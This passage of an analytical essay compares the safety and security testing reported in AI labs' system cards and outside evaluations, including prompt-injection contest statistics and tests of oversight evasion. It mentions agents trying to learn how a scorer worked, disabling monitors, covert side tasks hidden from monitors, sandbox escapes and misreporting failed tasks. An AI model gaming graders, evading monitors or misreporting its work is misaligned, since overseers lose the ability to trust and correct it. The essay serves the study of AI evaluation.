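The Astra card also has a section on what OpenAI calls verbalized metagaming, which is a model's written reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. This behaviour would have been highly relevant in July, when OpenAI's agents tried to figure out how a scorer worked.

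OpenAI's safety overview, like Anthropic's card, uses the term "red-teaming" in connection with misuse. It compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests from real use and from human red teamers. Astra gave safer answers and refused fewer harmless requests. OpenAI says the improvement extends to conversations that are dangerous in context even though no single request is openly harmful. That goes further than checking for forbidden words, but the danger still comes from what a user wants.

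Google splits its reporting between documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) is meant to provide essential information about the model, including its limitations and safety performance. For Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier model, Google DeepMind published a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework. Counting only the tests in a model card would underestimate Google's testing, just as counting only those in Anthropic's card leaves out the Risk Report.

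Google's testers looked for situations in which Gemini 3 Pro might give "threat actors" enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to cause severe harm. They drew on published research, case studies, surveys of experts and their own judgement. They describe their harm estimates as highly uncertain because there is little historical data, but use them to prioritise scenarios. This is security-style threat modelling, which suits the subject because a biological weapon, for example, needs somebody who wants to use it.

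Meta has changed the most. Its February 2025 framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Meta's later *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* also describes tests for loss of control, and concludes that the remaining risk from using Muse Spark in the Meta AI assistant is acceptable in all three areas. The report also covers harmful content and the model's general behaviour, but Meta places these outside the framework's catastrophic risks. A habit of misreporting failed tasks would probably fall outside them too, so a bad result would not breach the framework's limits.

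Meta repeated the three sets of tests on a version of the model that runs several agents at once on a hard problem. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* concludes that this version stays within the same risk thresholds as the original. OpenAI's July incident shows why retesting was a good decision.

In a post on how it builds and tests its models, Meta promised that these reports would include "where our evaluations fell short". If Meta keeps this promise, that information will help readers more than a longer list of passed tests would. A report's coverage of loss of control can be based on anything from a single benchmark to a long investigation, and outsiders can judge which it was only if the report describes the tests' weaknesses.

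### Two studies of prompt injection

Studies of product security have a narrower aim than system cards. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which people attacked 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios. Participants sent 1.8 million prompt-injection attacks, and more than 60,000 of them made an agent break its rules, for example by revealing data or making a forbidden financial transaction. The success rate was a little over 3%, but this figure combines results from skilled attackers and beginners, and from first attempts and attacks that people already knew would work.

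A company's own staff would have struggled to make 1.8 million attempts. A contest like this also attracts people who think of attacks that a small team would miss. But the contest gave no prizes for finding agents that broke the same rules during ordinary work, so it was unlikely to reveal how often that happens.

Google has published a similar study of its own model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests using automated attacks that adapt to the model's defences and try to make it send a user's private information to an attacker. One of the paper's lessons is that a more capable model isn't necessarily more secure.

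Neither study overstates its scope. Both titles identify the subject as security, and the second is limited to one type of attack.

### Who else tests the models

Anthropic ran most of the tests in the Mythos 5.1 card itself. It also gives outside evaluators versions of a model with and without training to refuse harmful requests, and uses their findings when deciding whether to release the model. The outside work on recent Claude models shows that findings depend heavily on what the evaluators agree to examine.

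METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days through an API that also showed the model's reasoning. It gave the model a few tasks. One, called Sunlight, was to carry out open-ended research and write it up. Another was a constrained version of a popular competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

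All of this work was about whether the model could do AI research, and METR's unpaid agreement with Anthropic for this assessment was limited to that subject. A reader who sees METR's name in a system card could easily assume that it had also checked the model for deception, because METR is well known for its reports on misbehaving agents. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR discloses these terms at the top of the summary, which makes the result easier to judge, but the assessment was not a fully independent audit.

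METR assessed Mythos 5.2 under the same terms. Its summary (2026) gives its observations of an early version of the model as of 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release. METR thought the model was a substantial improvement on Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers but probably could not fully automate AI research.

METR refers readers to a later, broader assessment, for which it had much more of Anthropic's internal information. According to Mowshowitz, the assessment put the acceleration of AI research inside the company at a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. He thinks Anthropic should have treated its threshold for automated research as crossed when it released Mythos 5.2. Ten days with access to only the model could not have produced that estimate or shown whether anyone at Anthropic would notice if an agent disabled a monitor.

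Apollo Research's request for white-box access addresses a different gap. The Mythos 5.1 card has a section on what Anthropic's staff found by examining the model's internals, and outside evaluators who see only the model's text can't repeat that work.

The UK institute tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, and Anthropic gives the results their own section in the card's alignment chapter. According to Anthropic, the institute's hacking test in July required the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It was designed as a dangerous-capability test, and the table above would have counted it as one, because the table counts tests by their planned purpose and leaves out what they reveal by accident.

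### How coverage has changed since 2025

In spring 2025, critics complained that some reports covered too little overall. Fortune reported that an AI governance expert found Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro meagre, and that Meta's card for Llama 4 had drawn similar criticism. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model. Product security is unlikely to have displaced other topics in reports that contained so little.

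That July, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared what seven companies had reported about their tests for dangerous capabilities. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found large differences even for chemical and biological weapons, a risk that most safety frameworks include. It found that Anthropic had reported more than ten chemical and biological tests of Claude Opus 4, including a trial of how much the model helped people acquire biological weapons. It found moderately detailed reporting for Gemini 2.5 Pro and no reported tests for DeepSeek's R1.

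The chemical and biological tests take up 16 pages in both Anthropic's Opus 4 card and its Mythos 5.1 card. So the later card's long chapters on prompt injection and alignment have not reduced the space given to those tests.

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), from the same summer, found a much bigger gap in public benchmarks. It used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and propensities in the EU's Code of Practice. More than half of the relevant questions tested for hallucination, and none tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

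This is strong evidence of a gap but weak evidence that security framing caused it, because hallucination is not a security risk in the usual sense. The format of the benchmarks is a simpler explanation. A question with a known answer is easy to write and score, but testing whether an agent will evade oversight requires an environment, tools and some form of oversight. Prandi and colleagues chose benchmarks made up of questions, so they were bound to find few tests for evading oversight.

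The 2026 cards show that developers now use tests that could fill part of the gap. SHADE-Arena, included in the Mythos 5.1 card, tests whether an agent can complete a harmful side task during ordinary work without a monitor noticing. The UK institute's self-replication tasks and the measures of AI research that Anthropic and METR use address the other two missing capabilities. The zeros from 2025 therefore don't describe what leading labs test today, though they may still be fairly accurate for a smaller developer that relies on public question sets.

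Anthropic's cards also grew rapidly within a single year. The company published one for Mythos Preview in April 2026, one for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, two in September and another in November. The September card for Mythos 5.1 has four sections on abilities that could help a model evade safeguards. The corresponding part of the November card has at least nine, judging by the section numbers Mowshowitz lists.

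The November card also has sections on impossible tasks, sandbox escapes and whether the model would publish harmful software packages. Two of these subjects had come up in the summer's incidents. Over the same period, Anthropic kept its sections on prompt injection and malicious influence campaigns. Mowshowitz focused on what was new, so his list records additions better than removals.

At Anthropic, then, published work on misalignment grew while published work on product security continued, and Meta added a third risk domain to its existing two. The growth in misalignment coverage suggests that security testing was not simply displacing other work. That coverage might still have grown faster without the security work, and neither company publishes the staffing figures that could settle this. The five cards in about seven months suggest another pressure on testers' time, because staff have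 to repeat most tests for every new model, whatever mix of tests the company prefers.
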